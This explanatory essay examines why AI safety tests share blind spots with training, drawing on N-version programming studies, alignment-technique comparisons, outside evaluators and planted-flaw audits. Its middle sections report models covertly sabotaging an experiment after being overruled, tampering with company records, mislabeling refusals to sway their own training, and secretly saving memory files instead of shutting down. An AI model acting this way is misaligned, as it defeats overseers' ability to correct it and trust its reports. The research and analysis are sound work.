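| List of risks | The team writes it down | Nobody mentions it |
| Training | The agent loses reward for deleting files without asking | The agent earns the same reward whether or not its logs are accurate |
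| Test scenarios | Some tasks make deletion a tempting shortcut | No task gives the agent a reason to change a log |
| Pass mark | At most one unapproved deletion in 1,000 tasks | None |
| Odd results | Staff investigate a missing file | Staff assume that a missing log entry is a software fault |

An agent that altered its logs could pass every test if its developers had not thought to check for this. Everyone on the team would condemn the behavior if they saw it, so their standards are not at fault. Developers can also foresee a risk but not test for it. Before April 2025, OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy but had not included it in the release tests.

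Expectations affect the last step even when people reason well. Suppose a gap in the log is 20 times as likely if the agent has tampered with the log as if it hasn't. A reviewer who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance of tampering should raise that to 69 percent after seeing the gap. One who started at 0.1 percent should rise to only 2 percent, and will probably attribute the gap to a software fault.

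### Twenty-seven programs with some of the same mistakes

A second team might fill the gaps in the first team's list, but only if it overlooks different things. Software engineers faced a similar question with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the output that most of the programs produce becomes the result. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

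Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using one set for every program could have removed the same faults from all of them.

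They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

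To check whether chance could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson calculated

$$z = \frac{K - nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}}$$

where $K$ is the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed, $n$ is the number of tests, and $P$ is the probability of such a joint failure if the programs are independent. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence. The result was 100.51.

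#### Why separate people made the same mistakes

The students had misunderstood some of the same geometry and arithmetic. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student considered only one of the two possible angles, zero and 180 degrees. Programs from different universities also shared failures. One from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs.

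*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later found a second cause. Some programs contained different logical errors but failed on the same inputs, because certain special cases were hard to handle in several parts of the program.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested, but did not test, that the reason may be that debugging removes individual slips more easily than misconceptions that programmers share. Training may filter flaws in a similar way.

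The earlier formula for the extra risk of using the same raters twice also applies to two separate teams if some failures are harder to foresee than others. Eckhardt and Lee published a similar model of software failures in 1985. Suppose that three quarters of possible failures are easy to foresee and a team overlooks 5 percent of them, while the rest are hard and it overlooks 80 percent. One team then overlooks about 24 percent of all failures. If every failure had that same 24 percent chance of being overlooked, about 6 percent would get past both teams. Because some failures are harder to foresee, about 16 percent get past both ($0.75 \times 0.05^2 + 0.25 \times 0.8^2$), and nearly all of these are hard ones.

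#### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who had helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the problem was too small, that the student programmers had worked too casually, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis claimed that rigorous development would have eliminated most of the faults. The critics cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 removed before acceptance.

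In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had not tested whether the programs failed independently. Counting identical faults doesn't test this, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, developed with a method close to UCLA's, did test for independence and also rejected it. Knight and Leveson added that their programs failed on only 0.07 percent of inputs on average, lower than the rates published for the critics' earlier experiments, although those experiments may have used harder inputs.

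They also noted that identical faults made up a much larger share of the faults found after acceptance in the UCLA study, two of five. These numbers are very small, but they fit the idea that shared mistakes are harder to remove.

In their reply, Knight and Leveson answer the charge that poor programming produced the result, but nobody had run a controlled comparison of development methods, so the critics could still be right that a better method would reduce the overlap in failures. Knight and Leveson did not claim that N-version programming was useless. In their experiment, groups of three programs failed on about 0.004 percent of inputs, far less often than single programs. The individual failure rates imply that groups of three would have failed on about 0.0001 percent of inputs if the programs had failed independently.

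#### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents from several companies. The agents attempted 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. On one million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

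The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program that accounted for more than half of all failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

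Researchers disagree about how much the specification was to blame. Knight and Leveson thought none of the common faults came from ambiguity in it. Ron and colleagues trace most of the agents' errors to weak points in the specification, including a real ambiguity about angles, although the mistake about circles seems more like a geometry error. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect a shared specification of causing common mistakes, but its author knows of no published study that tests this. Neither experiment can settle the question, because every program in each was written from the same specification.

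### What carries over to separate AI teams

The closest parallel is Knight and Leveson's argument that if programmers are likely to make a certain mistake, people who construct test data are likely to make it too. They cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. An AI team that doesn't foresee a failure during training has the same difficulty when designing its tests, and a separate team may also find that failure hard to foresee.

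The parallel is weaker in other respects. The students' program had a correct output for every input, so Knight and Leveson could count every joint failure. No one has a complete list of the ways an AI model can go wrong, so no one can count how many two teams have both overlooked. The students were also told to work in isolation, whereas AI researchers read one another's papers and use many of the same public tests. The researchers' expectations probably overlap more as a result, though the experiment can't show by how much.

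A second AI team should also help more than a second program. In a vote among three programs, two that make the same mistake outvote the one that is correct. When teams look for risks, one team's discovery is enough if the others take it seriously. In the example above, a second team would reduce the share of overlooked failures from 24 to 16 percent, compared with 6 percent if the teams' oversights were independent.

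### Seven alignment techniques with overlapping weaknesses

A developer that can't foresee every failure may combine several alignment techniques, so that one works where another doesn't. Dung and Mai asked whether the main techniques would fail under the same conditions. They posted their analysis in 2025, and Dung and Mai published the final version in July 2026. It covers seven techniques:

- RLHF, which trains a model on human preferences.
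- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judges answers by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and a new model learns from the combined result.
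- Representation engineering, which finds and changes activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

Dung and Mai set these against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. Their table gives the following results:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
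| Developers will not accept the cost or lost performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
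| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehavior | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models apply their alignment training in dangerous ways in new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have the same weaknesses, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because it uses no AI feedback. These three are also the easiest to add to current training methods. Using all three would give a developer little protection against a condition that defeats one of them. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since the only condition in the table that clearly defeats both is dangerous generalization.

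The table records the judgment of two researchers, based on published work, and they call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Each entry shows whether a technique might fail but not how likely it is to, so two techniques with the same entries could still fail at different times. The table does not cover tests, so it cannot show how often training and testing fail together.

Some of the table's entries don't match the explanations in the text. The text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. Adding these would give it four weaknesses instead of two, which undermines the paper's claim that it has among the fewest. The text also describes extreme or sudden gains in ability as a weakness of Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear.

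The seven conditions are the ones developers expect. If an eighth condition would cause both debate and representation engineering to fail, combining them would be less safe than it appears from the table.

### What a wider search found in summer 2026

Anthropic's newer models did much better than earlier ones on the fictional blackmail tests, but those tests covered only a few ways for an agent to misbehave. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for other ways. The researchers, some of them from Anthropic, imagined workplaces where a failure could do harm and wrote them up as simulated deployments. They ran these with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI model plays the people and systems around the model being tested. They then read the transcripts and adjusted the scenarios to explore what they found.

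To estimate how often a behavior occurred in three of the four scenarios, they ran each one 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 classify the results. The four kinds of failure were:

| Failure | Main example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled an experiment it objected to and reported success | 11 of 20 runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1 of 20 for Kimi K2.6, and none for ten other models |
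| Assisting fraud | GPT-5.5 removed a founder's payment to himself from a company record | Record tampering in 13 of 20 runs for GPT-5.5, and between 0 and 20 of 20 for other models |
| Motivated mislabeling | Claude models, acting as judges, labeled refusals as compliance | 62 to 86 percent of labels for five Claude models, and 1 to 14 percent for four others |
| Coaching a whistleblower | Claude Opus 4.5 gave an employee evidence and helped her to write a post revealing a misleading safety result | No reliable count |

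In the sabotage example, the project lead overruled Gemini's objection. Gemini then replaced a file with zeros, so the training ran normally but the planned change had no effect. It admitted this only after the lead asked direct questions.

The researchers first noticed the mislabeling by accident, while reviewing transcripts from other audits. They then tested it with 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, an instruction such as helping to run a surveillance system. Judge models had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the judges also read that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to behave this way.

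Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that the label "compliant" would discourage refusals, its error rate fell to 3 percent. The transcripts and the question were the same, so the expected effect on training had changed its labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a near-zero misbehavior rate on AM-Bench's varied dilemmas, gave the wrong label 82 percent of the time under the original wording.

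A stricter definition of "non-compliant" lowered Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 86 to 7 percent, mostly because the model now declined to give a label. In another experiment, judges had the looser definition and a formal option to decline, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 27 percent of the time.

Such mislabeling could hide a failure the search is meant to find. When the researchers asked the model running a Petri audit to add a label at the end, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs under the original consequence, while GPT-5.4 made no such mistakes. A judge that shares a model's objection to an instruction may therefore approve the model's disobedience.

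These frequencies do not rank the models fairly, because the researchers refined the scenarios against particular models and chose mislabeling transcripts involving values that Claude models often defend. Some models may also have realized that they were being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised this possibility in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, but it secretly sabotaged the experiment about as often in those runs (7 of 12) as in the others (4 of 8).

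The search was wider than the blackmail tests, but people still had to imagine the workplaces and decide which transcripts looked bad. Its results are good evidence that the earlier tests missed other failures in models that passed them, but they can't show how many failures remain.

### Learning from incidents and critics

Developers can reply that their expectations change as they learn from accidents, users and outside researchers, so a failure that nobody foresaw this year can be included in next year's training and tests. For example, Lynch and colleagues wrote a scenario based on an incident in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. In their simulation, Gemini was told to shut down but instead secretly saved a copy of its memory files.

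This is a strong objection to the idea that shared expectations must hide the same failure forever. But after developers fix the known problems, the remaining ones may still not be independent. Knight and Leveson rewrote their specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it, and their programmers still made mistakes in common.

The timing matters more for a decision to release. A developer can use an incident after release to improve the next version and its tests, but it did not have that evidence when it approved the current one. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one out of every 100,000 conversations. A trial with 10,000 conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including a case. After release, at 10 million conversations a day, there would be about 100 cases a day. The developer could learn from them quickly, but users would already have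 been harmed.

A slow release can give the developer time to learn from early failures if they are visible, limited and reversible. It helps much less if one failure can do lasting damage, or if the model hides what it has done. In the sabotage example, the logs showed a successful run, so the developer would have had no incident to learn from if the project lead had not asked. New permissions cause a similar problem, because a model's record in chat contains no incidents involving tools it did not yet have.

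Outside critics can correct a developer's expectations before release if they have access to the model and enough time to test it. The developer must also be willing to delay the release if the critics find something its own tests were not designed to measure. Findings reported after the release can support a decision to withdraw or repair the model, but they do not make the original approval more justified.

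## How to make a test more independent of training

A test is independent of training if their errors have unrelated causes. Having an outside organization run the test does not guarantee this. An outside evaluator that uses the developer's judge model, takes prompts from the same public collection or hires raters through the same vendor will tend to miss what the developer missed.

Two miss rates show how strong the dependence is. Let $m_0$ be the share of flaws that a test misses when researchers plant flaws at random, and $m_1$ the share it misses among flaws that survived training. Their ratio is

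$$d = \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If $d$ is 1, surviving training does not make a flaw harder for the test to find. In the earlier example, the training raters missed 26 percent of planted flaws and 65 percent of surviving ones, so $d$ was 2.5. It would still be 2.5 if the same raters did the same work for an outside company.

A test can have a low ratio and still be weak. Suppose an outside test misses 80 percent of flaws of every kind, so $d = 1$. In the same example, the probability of the flaw would be 21.9 percent after a pass on this test, 18.7 percent after a pass from the training raters, and 15.5 percent after both. A weak independent test is therefore worth adding to a shared one, but it may be a poor replacement.

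To judge whether a test is independent of a particular model's training, one has to know who wrote the questions, who or what scored the answers, and where the prompts came from. Little of this can be learned from the evaluator's name. Scale AI helped OpenAI find raters for InstructGPT and later became an evaluator for the US government, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. But the tests it planned could cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, where answers are often easy to verify, and its evaluation lab may use different people from its rating business.

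Each of the usual measures removes some shared sources and can leave others in place:

| Measure | What it can remove | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters with more time and tools | The original raters' haste, ignorance and habits | Tastes that both groups have, instructions, prompts |
| Known answers and later outcomes | Raters, rubric and judge model | Prompts, and expectations about what to check |
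| Prompts from real use | Situations chosen for training | The scorer, and uses that do not exist yet |
| Another laboratory's tests | The developer's prompts, rubric and some expectations | Errors and expectations common to the field |
| Outside or embedded evaluators | The developer's expectations, and any source they replace | Whatever they borrow from the developer |

### New raters, known answers and later outcomes

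New raters help most when they don't share the original raters' reasons for making errors. Giving them more time and a search engine can reduce errors caused by haste and ignorance, but not those caused by a liking for flattery. A developer can look for common errors before the test by giving both groups answers of known quality. Suppose each group misjudges 20 answers out of 100. If their errors were unrelated, both groups would misjudge roughly 4 of the same answers, or a few more if some answers are hard for everyone. If they misjudge 15 of the same answers, the new group adds little to the test's independence.

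Screening can cancel the benefit of using new raters for a test. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly because they agreed with its researchers, so new raters who passed the same screening would tend to make the researchers' mistakes too.

A test with known correct answers can be scored without raters, a rubric or a judge model. Where no answer key exists, a judge that commits to its own answer before grading can sometimes replace one, if it is much better at the task than the model being tested. New criteria can also expose a fault without new judges, as the physicians' consensus criteria did in HealthBench. But somebody still has to choose the questions, and an answer key covers only those with definite answers, so a model could name every capital city correctly and still encourage reckless plans.

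Developers can use later outcomes to test models on some tasks that answer keys can't cover. They could check whether a repaired program was still working a month later, or whether people who followed the model's advice came to regret it. Outcomes can also be misleading; for example, people who ask for medical advice may get worse for reasons unrelated to the answer. Some outcomes depend on the same human judgment as the training data, as when a satisfaction survey reflects the same taste as a thumbs-up. Most outcomes also arrive too late to inform the release decision.

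### Prompts from real use

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Tests built from real conversations address this weakness because they can include situations that nobody thought to write. Real conversations may also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested than invented dilemmas do.

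Developers train on real conversations too, so a random split doesn't separate the test set enough from the training data. A developer could make the test prompts less like the training prompts by keeping all conversations from certain customers, later dates or certain kinds of use out of training. The developer should also sample rare uses on purpose. If 2 percent of conversations involve tools, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 of them.

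Changing the prompts does nothing about the scorer. If a random sample of $n$ conversations contains no failures, the true failure rate is probably (with 95 percent confidence) below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 conversations, a developer would need 30,000 conversations with no detected failures, assuming the scorer catches every failure. If the scorer misses 65 percent of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ such conversations becomes $3/(0.35n)$, so the same 30,000 show only that the rate is below about one in 3,500. A scorer that doesn't recognize the failure would find no cases in any number of conversations.

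For new tools or permissions, somebody must still invent the situations, and the invented ones depend on that person's expectations.

### Tests from another laboratory

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI's August report describes tests of how models handle conflicting instructions and attempts to get around safeguards, and whether they invent facts or scheme, which means secretly pursuing their own goals.

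A developer cannot easily train toward tests it has never seen. The exchange also replaced one company's ideas about failure with another's, and a rival has a commercial reason to find faults. All of this makes the prompts, rubrics and expectations more independent.

The gain is smaller when the laboratories resemble each other. They may train on much of the same text and hire raters from the same pool, and their researchers read the same papers. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, so a rival's judge model may approve some of the same mistakes as the developer's own judge.

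Timing also limited the exchange, because the models were already public. The results could influence later models but not the decision to release these. Repeating the exchange with the same tests would be less informative once each company knew what the other was looking for.

### Outside and embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators can look for failures that nobody at the company has listed. OpenAI says it asks them to apply their own methods to early versions of its models, which preserves more independence than giving them a finished set of questions. But outsiders may share some of the developer's expectations because the whole field holds them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An outsider who tested only in chat would have missed the same agentic failures as the developer.

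Some evidence suggests that outsiders find different things. A staff member from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reports that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with someone from Redwood Research, also revealed new weaknesses.

Outside reviewers can also correct a developer's interpretation of the evidence it has collected. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that risks from automated research were low, using a survey about how people used its model as evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, partly because the survey's small sample and wording made it weak evidence. It is harder for reviewers to notice a failure that left no trace in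 the developer's material.

Outsiders who use AI models in their own analysis may introduce a new shared source. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside investigators had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers' judgment. If such agents overlook the same behavior as the models they investigate, the human investigators may never see it.

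#### What happened to the September 2026 pledges

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months and can examine training as well as the finished model. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access".

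However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that in the negotiations that followed, as late as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

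On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR can't see customer data or model architecture. Without customer data, it can't directly compare the company's test prompts with what customers ask, so the arrangement does more to make tests independent of the company's expectations than of its prompt distribution. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

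OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed |
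| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training |

Apollo will examine a training-design argument, that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, and behavioral evidence on whether strong tests bring out such behavior. A team that can see the materials behind both could notice if they depend on the same rubric or judge. Transluce's task is even more relevant to this problem because it concerns coverage, and an expectation shared by training and testing leaves a gap in what the tests cover.

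The evaluators have much less access than an employee. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's team can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, a critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that interviews with staff "help you find your blind spots."

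Her point matters for independence because if the developer chooses the documents and the people, its idea of what is relevant also limits the outside assessment. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also says the access should help evaluators to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". METR's freedom to set its own priorities within the chosen training run gives this claim some support. So far, Anthropic has come close to meeting its pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI's first agreements fall short of the pledge Altman made.

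Financial ties between evaluators and developers raise a separate concern. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. A financial tie may make evaluators less willing to report a flaw they have seen, even if it doesn't make them miss the same flaws as the developer. The public would learn equally little whether evaluators missed a flaw or failed to report it.

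### Estimating a shared error with two outside checks

Measuring an error that a whole panel of judges shares takes an outside check, and one imperfect check is not enough. Write the panel's average score as $R = q + e$, where $q$ is an answer's true quality and $e$ is the panel's error. The outside check gives $\tilde q = q + \eta$, with an error $\eta$ of its own. Subtracting removes the true quality:

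$$R - \tilde q = e - \eta$$

If the two errors are unrelated, the variance of this difference is $\mathrm{Var}(e) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)$. Nothing in the result tells the two parts apart.

Afrin and Shihab show that a second check can separate them. Calculate the difference from each check and take the covariance of the two differences, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e-\eta_1,\; e-\eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(e) - \mathrm{Cov}(e,\eta_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(e,\eta_2) + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2)$$

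If the panel and both checks have unrelated errors, the last three terms are zero and only the panel's error remains. If the errors are related, the answer is wrong in a direction that depends on who shares them. The following illustration gives the panel an error variance of 0.6 and each check one of 0.5:

| Relation between the errors | Estimate from one check | Estimate from two checks |
|---|---|---|
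| All unrelated | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| The checks share an error of variance 0.3 with each other | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| The checks share an error of variance 0.3 with each other and the panel | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The last row is the dangerous one because two judge models with the panel's bias would make the panel look twice as good as it is.

The estimate covers the panel's whole error, including the part that differs from judge to judge. Disagreement measures that part, so a developer can subtract it. With $J$ judges and expected disagreement $\mathbb{E}[D]$, the shared part is

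$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = \mathrm{Var}(e) - \frac{\mathbb{E}[D]}{J-1}$$

as long as the judges' separate errors are independent. For the earlier panel of five with mostly shared errors, this gives $0.92 - 0.08/4 = 0.90$, which is correct.

Afrin and Shihab have confirmed the two-check method only on simulated scores, where the estimate came within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625, however noisy the checks were. On real math questions, they used the known answer as one check and a reward model as the other, and compared pairs of answers to the same question. With 80 pairs, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, far larger than the typical estimate of 0.017. They calculate that a useful result would need about 100,000 pairs.

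A fully reliable answer key would be enough on its own, because it has no error. The method is therefore most useful where no such key exists, but unrelated checks are hardest to find there. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned checks from different model families and found that the rank correlation between the checks' scores was 0.42 on math and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Checks that tend to rank answers in opposite orders can't both be good measures of quality. Comparing pairs also cancels any error that raises both answers' scores equally, so the method would not detect that a panel had overrated every answer to a question by the same amount.

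### Keeping a test out of training

Alignment researchers disagree about whether developers should train a model to pass their best tests or save those tests for the end. The argument for saving them starts with a hypothetical list of many training ideas, 10 percent of which produce an aligned model, meaning one whose goals match its developers' intentions. A test correctly classifies 90 percent of aligned models and 90 percent of misaligned ones.

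Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 produce aligned models, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 produce misaligned models, and 90 of those also pass. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, half the models that pass are aligned.

Now suppose the developer penalizes the model during training for failing the test. A small change may be enough to make a misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned. Training would then mostly teach misaligned models to pass, and only about 10 percent of models that passed would be aligned. On this view, using a test to reject models differs in kind from using it to train them, even though both select for a pass.

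Real developers do something in between. They use earlier models' test results to choose what to try next, which lets some information from the test into training. Defenders of the argument accept this, but point out that overfitting is usually much milder when people choose between finished models than when an algorithm directly adjusts a model to raise its score.

They also concede that saving the test helps little if aligned models are very rare and the test is poor. If 1 percent of ideas produce an aligned model, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the probability of alignment from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

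#### When training on the test can be better

A published reply uses the same rule of probability to reach a less general conclusion:

$$\text{odds of alignment after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}$$

In the example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the fraction is 9, so multiplying them gives even odds afterward. Training on the test lowers the fraction, but it may also raise the odds before the test by making more models aligned, so the odds afterward could rise or fall.

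Suppose that training on the test made 60 percent of models aligned, that all of these passed, and that 95 percent of misaligned models passed too. The test would then barely distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, yet 61 percent of passing models would be aligned, more than when the developer kept the test out of training. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models only to 30 percent, 31 percent of passing models would be aligned, and keeping the test out of training would be better.

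The reply suggests when the higher figure is plausible. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake a pass, so the pressure to pass may change its values, and those values may last as it becomes more capable. Late in training, a capable model may learn to pass without changing its values. The cost of failed runs also matters. Only 18 percent of models pass in the original example, so a developer would need between five and six full training runs on average to get one that did. A developer that can afford only one run has more reason to use everything it knows about alignment in that run.

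Another objection is that the ideas on the list are not independent. The same community invents them, so they may mostly work or mostly fail. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that 20 percent of the ideas work, and otherwise none do. The average is still 10 percent, but a developer that keeps trying until a model passes will get a pass in both cases. The passing model is aligned 69 percent of the time in the first case and never in the second, which gives 35 percent overall instead of 50. Each failed model should therefore lower the developer's confidence in the remaining ideas.

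#### Where a shared source undermines the 90 percent

The argument depends on the test catching 90 percent of the misaligned models that these training ideas produce. A developer that measured that rate on planted flaws may be wrong about the rate for these models. Suppose that half of the 900 misaligned models have flaws that the training raters couldn't recognize, and that the same raters score the test. If the test catches 90 percent of the models with flaws the raters can recognize and 10 percent of the rest, then 45 models from the first group and 405 from the second pass. With the 90 aligned models that pass, the total is 540, so only one passing model in six is aligned.

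The developer in this example kept every test question and score out of training, but the standard used to judge the test still entered training through the raters. Withholding a test prevents a model from learning to pass that particular test, and it works best when the people or rules behind the test are also new.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can test an audit by hiding a flaw in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever reward models would supposedly score highly, even when users would not want it. They first trained it on invented documents that described reward models as having certain biases, and then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents.

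Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and their methods included searching the data and finding features inside the model that corresponded to the objective. The team that failed could only talk to the model. The experiment covered only one model and four teams, but it suggests that access matters, which supports the demand for employee-level access.

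The designers did not tell the teams what the flaw was, but it was still one that the designers had been able to imagine. Biased reward models were also a familiar subject among alignment researchers, so the auditors may have found this flaw easier to think of than one that nobody had written about. A high success rate in such audits is therefore an optimistic estimate of how often auditors would find flaws that arise by accident and that nobody expects.

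To measure $m_1$ instead of $m_0$, a developer could plant the flaws first, put the models through its ordinary safety training, and audit only the models that still have the flaws. In the worked example about raters, 26 of every 100 planted flaws would survive, so the developer would have to plant about four flaws for each one the auditors could look for. If people outside the company chose the flaws, the result would also depend less on which flaws the developer can think of.

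### Measuring dependence and paying for it

A more direct experiment would start with several methods for detecting misbehavior and models with planted flaws. Researchers would train the models to avoid detection by one method. They would then measure how much less often the models misbehaved, and how much worse the other methods had become at detecting the remaining misbehavior. A method that worked as well as before would be suitable to reserve for the final test.

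Zhou's experiment with judge models has nearly this form. Qwen3-4B trained on its own verdicts, and three judges that took no part in the training became worse at catching its wrong answers. In the training run described earlier, the share of wrong answers caught fell by 47 percent for Qwen3-14B, 17 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 67 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Llama and Gemma both come from different companies than Qwen, yet Gemma's share fell more than Qwen3-14B's. These figures would help a developer choose a judge for the final test more than the companies' names would. The experiment needs a comparison group, though, because training can make the remaining mistakes harder for any judge to catch. Repeating the training with a reward based on known answers would show how much of the loss comes from optimizing against the judge.

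Such an experiment would measure dependence only for the flaws the researchers planted and the methods they included. It could not show how the methods would perform on a failure that none of their designers had foreseen. The result may also change when the developer changes the training, so researchers would need to recheck a method's independence for each new model.

The measures differ greatly in the labor and computing they require. Giving a rater an hour instead of three minutes for each answer multiplies the labor by 20. Reading 30,000 real conversations at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours. A judge model would be cheaper but could bring back the errors the developer wanted to avoid. Saving a test for the end may waste whole training runs, and the model misses whatever it would have learned from the test.

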